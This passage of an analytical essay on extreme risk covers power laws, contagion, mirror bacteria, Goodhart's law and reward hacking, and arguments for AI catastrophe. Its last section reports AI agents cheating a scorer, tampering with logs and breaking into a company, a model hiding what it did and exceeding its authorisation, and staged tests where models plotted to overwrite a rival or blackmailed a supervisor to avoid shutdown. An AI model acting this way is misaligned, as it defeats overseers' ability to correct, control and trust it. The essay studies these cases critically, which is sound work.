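From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* uses cut-offs to argue against people who doubt every specific story about extinction through AI but still give it a chance of a few percent. According to the essay, they reason that if something bad has happened, something vastly worse must have a chance of at least 1% or 5%. Under a pure power law with exponent *a*, an event at least as bad as the precedent has a 100^(−*a*) chance of being at least 100 times as bad as the precedent. That chance is 1% when *a* is 1, but only 0.01% when *a*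 is 2. So the inference works only if the exponent is about 1 or lower and no cut-off applies before harms reach that size. The essay is right that a smaller precedent establishes neither condition.

Its main example of how quickly probabilities can shrink is less convincing. The chance that 40 coins all land heads is less than one in a trillion, and it falls with each added coin, but this is because the coins are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has glued them all to a board, same side up. The chance of all heads is then at least 0.5%, however many coins there are. So we can learn little from the example about harms that spread from one part of a system to another or have a common cause.

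The essay also points to large random networks, where the chance of finding a path that visits every point exactly once jumps from almost zero to almost one as the number of links passes a threshold. But if we don't know which side of a threshold a system is on, our probability should reflect that. Suppose someone has good reason to think there is a 2% chance that a power grid has passed the point where one fault brings down the whole network. They should then put the probability that such a fault causes a total blackout at about 2%, even though the true chance is close to zero or one. As with the mugger, though, admitting that we might be wrong is not enough to justify the 2%.

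Someone who relies on a cut-off should therefore say what causes it and show that it lies below the level of a catastrophe. The size of the human population limits how many people a disaster can kill, but that limit doesn't rule out extinction. Limits can also rise. A data breach can't expose more records than the largest database holds, but databases grow, and companies increasingly keep their data with the same few cloud providers.

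Some limits depend on how people respond. Henderson and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 Covid-19 models, in which the bad forecasts tended to come from models that ignored how people change their behaviour as deaths rise. They expect similar feedback to limit cyberattacks. During the NotPetya attack in 2017, companies switched off their computers by hand, which they could do only because they heard about the attack before it reached them.

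## Why does it matter whether a hazard can spread by itself?

If a hazard makes more of itself, the harm can grow far beyond the original accident, and the people responsible may be unable to stop it. Companies could switch off their computers during the NotPetya cyberattack, but there is no comparable way to stop a plague. Taleb and colleagues base their precautionary principle on harms that spread, hoping to avoid condemning everything new.

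### A principle for a few cases

They sort risks by whether the tail is thin or fat, and by whether the harm stays local or can spread through a whole system. Their principle covers only harms that are fat-tailed, systemic and irreversible. For everything else they recommend ordinary risk management, comparing costs and benefits.

Limiting fat-tail arguments to hazards that can spread by themselves excludes several absurd cases. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but her mistake doesn't make anyone else step into traffic. If there were a monster in Loch Ness, it could only harm people there, and a bad plate of pasta harms only whoever eats it.

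Taleb and colleagues also claim that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic by studying how the parts of the system are connected, even without knowing what the harm would be. When the biologist Trevor Charles asked them for an example, they gave three in their *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014): panic spreading through an economy, overloads through a power grid, and infections through a population. The mechanisms differ, but in each case the harm passes along connections until it meets a boundary.

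If two islands exchange nothing, no harm can pass between them, and we can know this without listing the possible harms. But a connection carries only some kinds of harm. Air travel can spread influenza to nearly every city on Earth, but it can't spread a broken leg. So we can conclude that a harm will stay local if there are no connections, but to conclude that it will spread, we also need to know that the connections can carry it.

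### Do small risks add up to certain ruin?

Taleb and colleagues want to forbid these risks rather than weigh them, mainly because of an argument about ruin. If you take a tiny risk of losing everything, survive, and keep taking it, you will eventually lose everything with probability 1. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

Suppose, as in their example, that each exposure carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin. The chance of surviving *n* exposures is 0.9999^*n*, so the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. The arithmetic is correct, but ruin becomes nearly certain only if people keep taking the risk and the risk doesn't shrink too quickly.

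| The risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and | Total chance of ruin, however long people continue |
|---|---|
| never changes | 100% |
| falls by 1% each time | 1% |
| halves each time | 0.02% |
| people take it only once | 0.01% |

Risks often do shrink, because people learn from smaller accidents and improve their designs. (With ruin itself there is no second try, so the learning has to come from somewhere else.)

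The exposures also have to be separate gambles. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a new crop has some fatal property. Planting it for 30 seasons doesn't raise that chance to 30 in 10,000, because whether the crop has the property doesn't change from season to season. Planting 30 different crops would be much closer to taking 30 separate gambles.

The argument works better against a policy than against a single decision. If a government approved one new technology a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation, it would be accepting about a 1% chance of ruin per century. That is a good reason to limit the total risk from the whole series of approvals, but it doesn't make any one approval equivalent to certain ruin.

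Taleb and colleagues have a second reason for refusing to weigh ruin against benefits. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite, which means any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if a ban also has a tiny chance of leading to ruin, both options have infinite expected harm, and the method can't choose between them. Weitzman's theorem had the same problem before he added a cap.

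### When one case leads to another

The mathematics of spreading gives a better reason to single out these hazards. In a branching process, each case causes a random number of new cases, and *R* is the average number. If *R* is below 1, the spread eventually dies out, but if it is above 1, the spread can keep growing.

If *R* is 0.9, the first case leads to 0.9 more on average, those lead to 0.81, and so on. The total averages 1/(1−0.9), or 10 cases. If *R* is 1.1, the average grows without limit, but most outbreaks die out early by chance. Suppose the number of new cases that each case causes follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if each case had many contacts and a small chance of infecting each one. The chance *s* that an outbreak never dies out then satisfies *s* = 1 − e^(−1.1*s*), so *s* is about 18%.

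| Chance that one case leads to more than | *R* = 0.9 | *R* = 1 | *R* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases in total | 1.7% | 8% | 19% |
| 1,000 cases | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% | 18% |
| 1 million cases | practically zero | 0.08% | 18% |

If each case causes exactly one new case on average, outbreak sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, so the average size is infinite. Below one, the tail has a cut-off. Above one, there is a nonzero chance that an outbreak will keep growing until something outside the model stops it.

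This is why a record of small outbreaks can mislead. At an *R* of 1.1, about four outbreaks in five die out, much as they would at 0.9. But after ten separate introductions, the chance that at least one has taken off is 86%. The ruin argument's warning about repeated risks is sound here, at least until *R* changes.

Real outbreaks usually run out of victims, because more and more of the people they reach are already immune or dead. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody catches the disease twice, the equation for *s* also gives the share of people whom a large outbreak eventually infects. That share is 18% when *R* is 1.1 and 94% when *R* is 3. It reaches 99% when *R* is about 4.7, which would still leave 80 million of the world's 8 billion people uninfected.

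People also stay at home, close borders and develop vaccines. Taleb and colleagues add that oceans, deserts and mountains have kept most natural shocks local, though ships and aircraft now cross these barriers. They point out that natural selection works against very lethal diseases, which kill their hosts before the hosts can infect others. The exceptions tend to be diseases that have recently jumped from another species.

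So an *R* above 1 is far from enough to cause extinction. The hazard would also have to reach almost everyone and survive the deaths of its victims, perhaps by living in soil or in other species.

### Reactors and crops

Taleb and colleagues use nuclear power and genetically modified crops to show how their principle divides technologies. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied such accidents extensively, and the damage falls far short of global. Governments can therefore weigh costs and benefits as long as nuclear power stays small enough to keep the threats local. If its use grew very large, Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle to it too.

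They would put severe limits on the crops at once. Their argument combines several claims:

- The crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody could then remove the new genes.
- Farmers plant the same few varieties over huge areas. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified, and corn is an ingredient of countless processed foods.
- Traditional breeders make small changes over many generations, so mistakes die out locally. Engineers can move a gene from a fish to a tomato in one step, and farmers may plant the result everywhere before anyone has seen how it behaves.

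Weitzman had appealed to natural selection for the opposite conclusion, that such crops pose little danger.

Plant scientists objected strongly. The Parrott Lab, a research group at the University of Georgia, reasoned that a catastrophe would require a modified variety to become the whole world's food supply and a disease to then destroy it. But no plant species grows everywhere. Adapting a crop to a new region takes many more genes than anyone has seen move between plants, and few if any strains of plant disease can live in every climate. A conventionally bred crop could in theory cause the same disaster, so whatever danger exists doesn't come from genetic engineering.

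This is only one scenario, and Taleb and colleagues would say they don't need to name one. Critics also dispute the premise that the crops spread. *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole* denies that any vegetable, modified or not, can spread uncontrollably across the planet. It adds that genetically modified organisms aren't a single category with a single risk. Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs* says that none of the studies Taleb and colleagues cite predicts ruin on the scale their principle requires.

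Taleb and colleagues draw a sharp line between breeding and engineering, but their reply to Charles contains some evidence against it. The reply lists methods of changing plants, ranked by a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report according to how likely they are to have unintended effects. As Taleb and colleagues point out, three of the four riskiest are forms of genetic engineering. But the riskiest is mutation breeding, which exposes plants to radiation or chemicals and which they don't count as engineering. And one engineering method, using a bacterium to transfer genes from a closely related species, ranks as safer than crossing two closely related species with pollen. They answer that the ranking concerns genetic surprises and might look different for ecological ones, which could be true but is a question for biologists.

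### Is the biology beside the point?

Taleb and colleagues think critics who ask for biological evidence commit a "carpenter fallacy". They compare this to asking the carpenter who built a roulette wheel, rather than a probabilist, whether a gambler will go broke. They say their argument about ruin is mathematical and needs no citations from biology. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, liked this reply.

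Knowing how to insert a gene doesn't make someone an authority on what the plant will do to an ecosystem in 50 years. A biologist who treats an absence of observed harm as proof of safety is making a statistical mistake.

A probabilist calculating the odds at roulette needs to know how many pockets the wheel has and whether it is level, and a carpenter may be the first to notice a tilt. Similarly, mathematics can show what follows if each new crop carries a chance of ruin that doesn't shrink, but not whether there is such a chance. A critic at Big Think wrote that knowledge of biology may be unnecessary for the mathematics, but that anyone who goes on to describe biological processes leading to ruin needs it.

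Suppose a gene for resisting a weedkiller escapes from a crop into a weed. In the branching process, its *R* depends on whether weeds with the gene leave more offspring than weeds without it. They will in a sprayed field, but in an unsprayed forest the gene has no obvious use and may even be a burden. So the gene could become a serious nuisance to farmers without spreading beyond farmland. Taleb and colleagues did eventually cite a report that documents the uncontrolled spread of modified plants. The report is relevant, but it is evidence of spread rather than ruin, and it is the kind of biological citation they said they didn't need.

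Their principle is therefore easier to defend than their main application of it. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' group, similarly concluded that, despite the elaborate argument about risk, the dispute still depends on how dangerous one thinks particular crops are.

### Mirror bacteria

A more recent warning about biology does supply the details. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution can't produce one, because it would have to reverse all of these molecules at once, but a laboratory might be able to make one.

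In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries argued in *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They say that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

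Their argument starts with the immune system, which normally clears the bacteria that constantly slip into our bodies through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. It recognises them largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use for recognition, and don't reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked, in animals and plants as well as people. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, many predators might be unable to digest it, and most natural antibiotics might not work on it.

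Food is the main difficulty, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow well on those alone.

Whether a mirror bacterium could invade the wild depends on the balance between these effects. Nobody knows the real death rates, but invented ones can illustrate this. Suppose that half of the ordinary bacteria in some soil die before they can divide, 40% from viruses and predators and 10% from starvation. Each survivor becomes two cells, so *R* is 1 and the population is stable. Now suppose that viruses and predators don't kill the mirror version, but it starves more often. If 55% starve, *R* is 0.9 and the invasion fails. If 45% starve, *R* is 1.1, and a single escaped cell has about an 18% chance of founding a lasting population. With 50 escaped cells, a lasting population is practically certain.

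Most of the dissent is based on that ignorance. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson says that science is nowhere near making a mirror organism and that nobody knows whether one could compete outside a laboratory. Another respondent doesn't take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making mirror life. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might hinder infection as well as help the bacterium hide.

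The point that mirror life is still distant is the weakest of these. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, and a danger that nobody can create yet is the easiest kind to prevent. The doubts about infection and competition are more serious. Scientists can investigate them without building the organism, for instance by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules.

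Scientific bodies have mostly responded with meetings and recommendations. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers discussed mirror life in Paris in June 2025, and The Debrief reports a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough. The US National Academies held a workshop that September but took no position. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual participants saying that significant evidence is lacking, that natural barriers may get in the way, and that a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins, might be a sensible place to stop. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. According to United Nations University's summary, the board wants a global forum to define red lines.

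Research practice has changed faster than written policy. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the pause partly to the field's small size and the absence of commercial money and state rivalry, which made stopping easier. Adamala and colleagues add that chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without mirror bacteria.

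This makes the case for strong precaution much better here than for modified corn. There is specific evidence that the organism could escape its natural controls, the harm would be very hard to reverse, and a ban on making it would sacrifice little. The ban would be sensible even if the probability of disaster were fairly low. Establishing this took specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, which is evidence against the idea that biological detail is a distraction.

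### Spreading is not the same as danger

The ability to spread raises the limit on how much harm a hazard could do, but it doesn't determine whether each copy does any. The common cold travels round the world every year without destroying civilisation. Taleb and colleagues mention that potatoes and tomatoes spread through the Old World without an environmental disaster, though they attribute this to the plants' long evolution and warn that one harmless introduction is weak evidence about the next.

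Popular products are a bigger problem for the test, because they spread too. If every person who tries the new pasta recommends it to two friends, its *R* may be well above 1. If an *R* above 1 were enough, the restricted principle would cover every successful invention and again prove too much.

Taleb and colleagues come close to treating wide use as systemic when they cite the amount of corn that people eat. Corn reaches consumers because farmers plant it and shops sell it. Vaccines also reach most of the world's children, yet Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination because they see no systemic risk in it. It is inconsistent to count wide use as systemic for corn but ignore it for vaccines.

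A stricter question is whether the hazard would keep spreading after people stopped making, buying and moving it. The pasta wouldn't, and corn would hardly spread, since it depends on farmers to sow it. An escaped gene might persist in wild relatives that benefit from it. A mirror bacterium that could live in soil would keep spreading. Software that copies itself is somewhere in between, because it needs computers that people could in principle turn off.

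People can still fail to stop in time if the damage appears late or they have come to depend on the product. Some of the worst hazards, such as asteroids, don't multiply. CFCs travelled through the whole atmosphere, but every molecule came from a factory, so a regulator who asked only whether they could reproduce would have approved them.

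## Does optimisation make extreme harm more likely?

Some harms come from a search, unlike the ozone loss caused by CFCs, which no factory was looking for a way to bring about. Suppose exactly one six-digit combination opens a safe. A child who presses six random digits has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, while a thief who searches for the combination by trying every one is certain to succeed.

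Some people worry about AI for a similar reason. Accidents are undirected, so they rarely lead to the worst possible states of the world. An attacker looks for extreme states, and so does a machine that optimises, meaning that it searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. A long record of mild accidents may therefore be a poor guide to what such a search would find.

### The best of a million

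How extreme a result a search finds depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose we take many random draws and keep the largest. With a normal distribution, the largest of a million draws is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of a billion is only about 6.1 above it. With a power law whose exponent is 2, the largest of a million draws is typically a little over 1,000 times the smallest possible value, and the largest of a billion is nearly 40,000 times.

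The search leaves the distribution unchanged, but the best of *N* draws usually comes from about its top 1/*N*. So a search can be dangerous even when the tail is thin. Suppose one engine design in a million explodes, and the designs that explode are also the most powerful. A builder who picks a design at random is almost certainly safe, but one who picks the most powerful of a million random designs has a 63% chance of picking one that explodes.

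The example depends on the link between power and explosions. A builder searching for the quietest engine might never come across a dangerous one.

### When a measure becomes a target

People rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they optimise a proxy, such as test scores for education. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

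A common proxy in AI is a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements to score another system's responses. Developers can train the system to get higher scores, or they can generate *N* responses and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-*N*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-*N* to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring response may be the one that the reward model most overrates.

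Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a grader measures it perfectly except for a bug. One answer in 10,000, good or bad, triggers the bug and gets a score of 100.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average quality of the answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5 |
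| 10,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 5.0 |

A moderate search nearly doubles the quality, but a very large one loses the whole gain. Someone who tested the grader on 1,000 answers would miss the bug nine times out of ten. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. If a reward model is wrong only in the top 1/10,000 of its scores, the fault has little effect on best-of-*N* until *N* approaches 10,000.

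### What the theorems say

In the mathematical results, a score is the sum of a response's true value and an error. A very high score can come from a high value, a large error, or both, and which is most likely depends on the tails of the distributions of value and error.

Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error is independent of value and follows the same distribution, a response with a value of 3 is over a million times as likely to score above 6 as a response with a value of 0, so a high score is good evidence of high value. If the error instead follows a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the better response is only about 0.6% more likely to score above 1,000, and nearly every score that high is due to error.

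*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about responses that score above a threshold. Both assume that value and error are independent and that value has a finite average.

- If the error has a fat tail (in a slightly stricter sense than usual) and the tail of value is sufficiently thinner, then the average value of these responses falls back to the average for all responses as the threshold rises.
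- If the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential and value has no upper limit, then their average value grows without limit.

A fat-tailed error is therefore not enough to make the search fail, because value might have a fat tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the case where both follow power laws. If value has the fatter tail, the score remains an excellent guide to value among the very best candidates. If the error has the fatter tail, score and value become negatively correlated among those candidates, so selecting more strictly leads to worse choices.

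They also derive a rough rule for power-law errors when value has an upper limit. Even if score and value have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained system's behaviour differs from the original system's. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores have a fat tail, some systems can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence. For example, suppose the original system's scores follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1. A new system behaves the same way, except that one response in 1,000 scores over a million. This raises the average score by at least 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.02, a tenth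 of the divergence from picking the better of two responses from the original system. If the responses' true value has a thin tail, such a small divergence can hardly improve it.

This theorem shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty, which may allow true value to grow too.

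The assumption of independence matters as much as the tail. Gui and colleagues compare several kinds of error when the true value has upper and lower limits.

| Error | What ever stronger selection does to true value |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of value | Raises it towards the maximum |
| Exponential tails, independent of value | Raises it to a plateau below the maximum |
| Power-law tails, independent of value | Eventually returns it to the average |
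| Normal, but most variable for bad responses | Can push it below the average |

In the last case, very high scores come mostly from bad responses even without a fat tail, because the scores of bad responses vary the most. A fatter tail also isn't always worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example where large errors tend to occur where value is low. Strong selection then drives value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail.

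### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues looked for fat tails in the scores given by two open reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also used a program to search for high-scoring text. If a system gave the best text the program found as 1% of its responses, its divergence would be about 13, hundreds of times higher than in the power-law example, and its average score would barely rise.

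This is decent evidence that these two models didn't have the dangerous kind of tail. But 30,000 samples provide little evidence about texts rarer than one in 30,000, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. The evidence about errors is also only indirect, because the measurements are of total scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model to stand in for human judgement and optimised against others that imitated it. The first model's score, treated as the true score, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from its scores, the true score followed *d*(α − β ln *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks when ln *d* is α/β − 1. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the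 true score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits training methods with no separate reward model.

If errors were thin-tailed and independent, the true score should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because text that a reward model scores too highly may also be text that people dislike. Over-optimisation alone is therefore not enough to infer a fat tail.

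More recent experiments find the same problem, but the damage varies a lot. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, generated 4,096 responses to each of a set of maths and multiple-choice questions, then applied best-of-*N* to random samples of up to 1,024 of them. As *N* grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. (They use "heavy tail" for scores that crowd near a fixed maximum, which is a different property from a fat tail.)

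In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model graded answers during training, and three stronger models checked its grades. The rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, with a similar pattern in trained systems of three sizes. But the stronger models rated the quality of the final answers less than 2% below its peak.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses to each question. The highest-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In the worst case, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random. A pool of 32 responses can't show what would happen with a million, so the same problem could still appear in the other 59 combinations under a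 stronger search.

### Is failing the goal a catastrophe?

In the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, "catastrophic" means that the optimised system does no better than the original. If a chatbot falls back to its untrained average, its developers have wasted money, but it hasn't hurt anyone. Optimisation causes extreme harm only if high scores come with states that are far worse than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, in theory, optimising a proxy score can make the expected true value infinitely bad if the proxy's errors have the fattest tails where true value is lowest, and true value has no lower limit. They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift but still has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Among 100,000 versions of the recommender, the best gives a satisfaction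 of 56,539, while the one with the highest proxy score gives 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider the simulation compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows how badly a reasonable proxy can fail when a system changes its users.

Real systems have limits, so no real tail goes on forever. A search can still fail within those limits, as it does in the grader example, where quality stays between 0 and 10. Limits restrict how bad the result can get, so we need to know the worst state the system can reach. A recommender that can only choose among existing cookery videos can't do much damage, but a program that controls a power grid could cut off power to hospitals.

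Developers can also put a limit on the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure in their theorems, but it can also remove the penalty for further losses. For example, if a trading program's reward stops falling once losses reach $1 million, the program scores the same whether it loses $1 million or $1 billion.

### Attackers don't behave like accidents

Human attackers are the clearest example of a search for ways to cause harm. In 1945 a bomber lost in fog hit the Empire State Building, and 14 people died. In 2001 hijackers chose large airliners carrying fuel for cross-country flights and flew two of them into the World Trade Center, killing more than 2,700 people. Nobody could have estimated the 2001 death toll from records of accidental crashes like the one in 1945.

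Accident rates are most misleading where safety relies on independent backups. Suppose a chemical plant has three safety systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a billion. A saboteur who has a 50% chance of disabling each system disables all three one time in eight.

Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose an attack would have a 1% chance of success at 99 sites and a 50% chance at one badly protected site. An attacker who picked a site at random would succeed about 1.5% of the time, while one who knew which site was weakest would succeed half the time. The criminals behind the MOVEit attack similarly exploited a flaw in software that many organisations shared. But attacks aren't always worse than accidents, since CrowdStrike's accidental release of a faulty update cost more than MOVEit.

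Defenders optimise too. If the owners of the hundred sites find the weak one first and bring it up to the standard of the others, the attacker's chance falls from 50% to 1%. But an attacker may need only one weakness, so defenders have to find nearly all of them. If a program has 20 serious flaws and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each, they have a 12% chance of finding them all.

Defences can also create new ways to cause harm. Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

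However, few attackers want the greatest possible harm. A ransomware gang wants money, so it has no use for a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay. Attackers can pursue profit very efficiently without coming close to ending civilisation, and most couldn't end it even if they wanted to. Past accident rates can be far too low as estimates of deliberate harm, but we can't infer how much higher the right estimate is just from the fact that attackers optimise.

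### Does this argument prove too much as well?

A pasta company that tests 1,000 recipes and sells the most popular one is optimising a proxy. So are markets, which reward profit, and recommendation systems, which mostly select for clicks and viewing time. Evolution has been selecting for offspring for billions of years. If optimisation by itself made catastrophe likely, we should be surprised to be here. (As with the collider arguments, our own survival is weaker evidence than it looks, but it isn't worthless.)

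Optimisation is a reason to expect extreme harm only if three conditions hold. Seriously harmful states must score well on the measure that guides the search, the optimiser must be able to find those states and bring them about, and people must be unable to notice what is happening and stop it in time.

The pasta company meets none of these conditions. The most popular recipe may have too much salt, but every recipe is still pasta, and customers who fall ill will complain.

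Recommendation systems come closer, because optimising them for engagement seems to favour some harmful content. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite researchers who blame the pursuit of engagement for spreading misinformation, polarisation and anger. But a recommender can only choose what to show people, and its owners can change what it optimises for, although they may be slow to do so if engagement makes them money.

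Markets have met the first two conditions at least once. Manufacturers wanted stable refrigerants, and CFCs sold well partly because they were stable. The same stability let them survive long enough to reach and damage the ozone layer, so the search for a better product led directly to the harm. Chemists noticed while there was still time to phase the gases out, which prevented a much worse outcome.

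Evolution is the strongest optimiser on this list. It has produced plagues and parasites, but other species evolve in response, and very lethal diseases tend to die out. It also searches only in small steps, and the organism has to survive each one, which is why it has never produced a mirror bacterium. An engineer, or a machine that can design organisms, doesn't have to take those steps, so evolution's long record offers little reassurance about what such a search might find.

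## Do arguments for AI catastrophe name a mechanism or rely on unknown unknowns?

Anyone who warns of catastrophe from AI should be able to describe a path to extreme harm and explain why people wouldn't stop it in time. Published warnings mostly describe three paths. AI systems might pursue goals that nobody intended and escape control, people might use AI for biological attacks or cyberattacks, or institutions might hand decisions to AI until people no longer have a say.

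Each path is a chain of steps, and some steps have much better support than others. Here, a step is "observed" if it has already happened, even on a small scale, "extrapolated" if it would require something already seen to grow much larger, and "conjectured" if nothing like it has happened.

### Losing control of a system with the wrong goals

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most explicit chain of reasoning. It has six premises, and he assigns each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

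| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | Partly observed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Observed |
| It is much harder to build a version that never seeks power in unintended ways than one that merely looks good enough to use | 40% | Extrapolated |
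| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Extrapolated |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Conjectured |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement of value |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board. Within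 four hours they developed a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The agents broke into a real company while trying to get a better score. Carlsmith's argument relies on this pattern, in which a system seeks access it shouldn't have because the access helps it reach another goal. But fooling a scoring program is very different from wanting lasting control over people. According to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, at least one agent refused to take part and called the attack malicious.

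It is still unclear why the agents behaved this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour comes from particular training runs. The harm is clearer than its mechanism, as it was in the early evidence on smoking.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at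 full speed for much longer. This is good evidence that alignment is hard. But OpenAI noticed the fault and cancelled the release, and corrections like that could interrupt the chain of events leading to catastrophe.

Older tests come closer to power-seeking. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite one in which a model plotted to overwrite a competing model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model) with its own. In another, a version of Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent a shutdown. Researchers had staged these situations, so the results show that models can act this way under the right conditions but don't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

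Carlsmith expects people to catch and correct many such failures while systems are weak, but he doubts this will be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects, and a more capable system will be better at predicting what its testers can notice. On this view, passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose one system in ten is deceptive, and deceptive systems pass a test 90% of the time while honest ones pass 99% of the time. A pass lowers the chance that a system is deceptive only from 10% to 9.2%, but a failure raises it to 53%. This reasoning is sound if there is evidence for the initial 10%. But if someone starts out certain that the system is deceptive and explains every pass as cunning, no test result could count against their theory.

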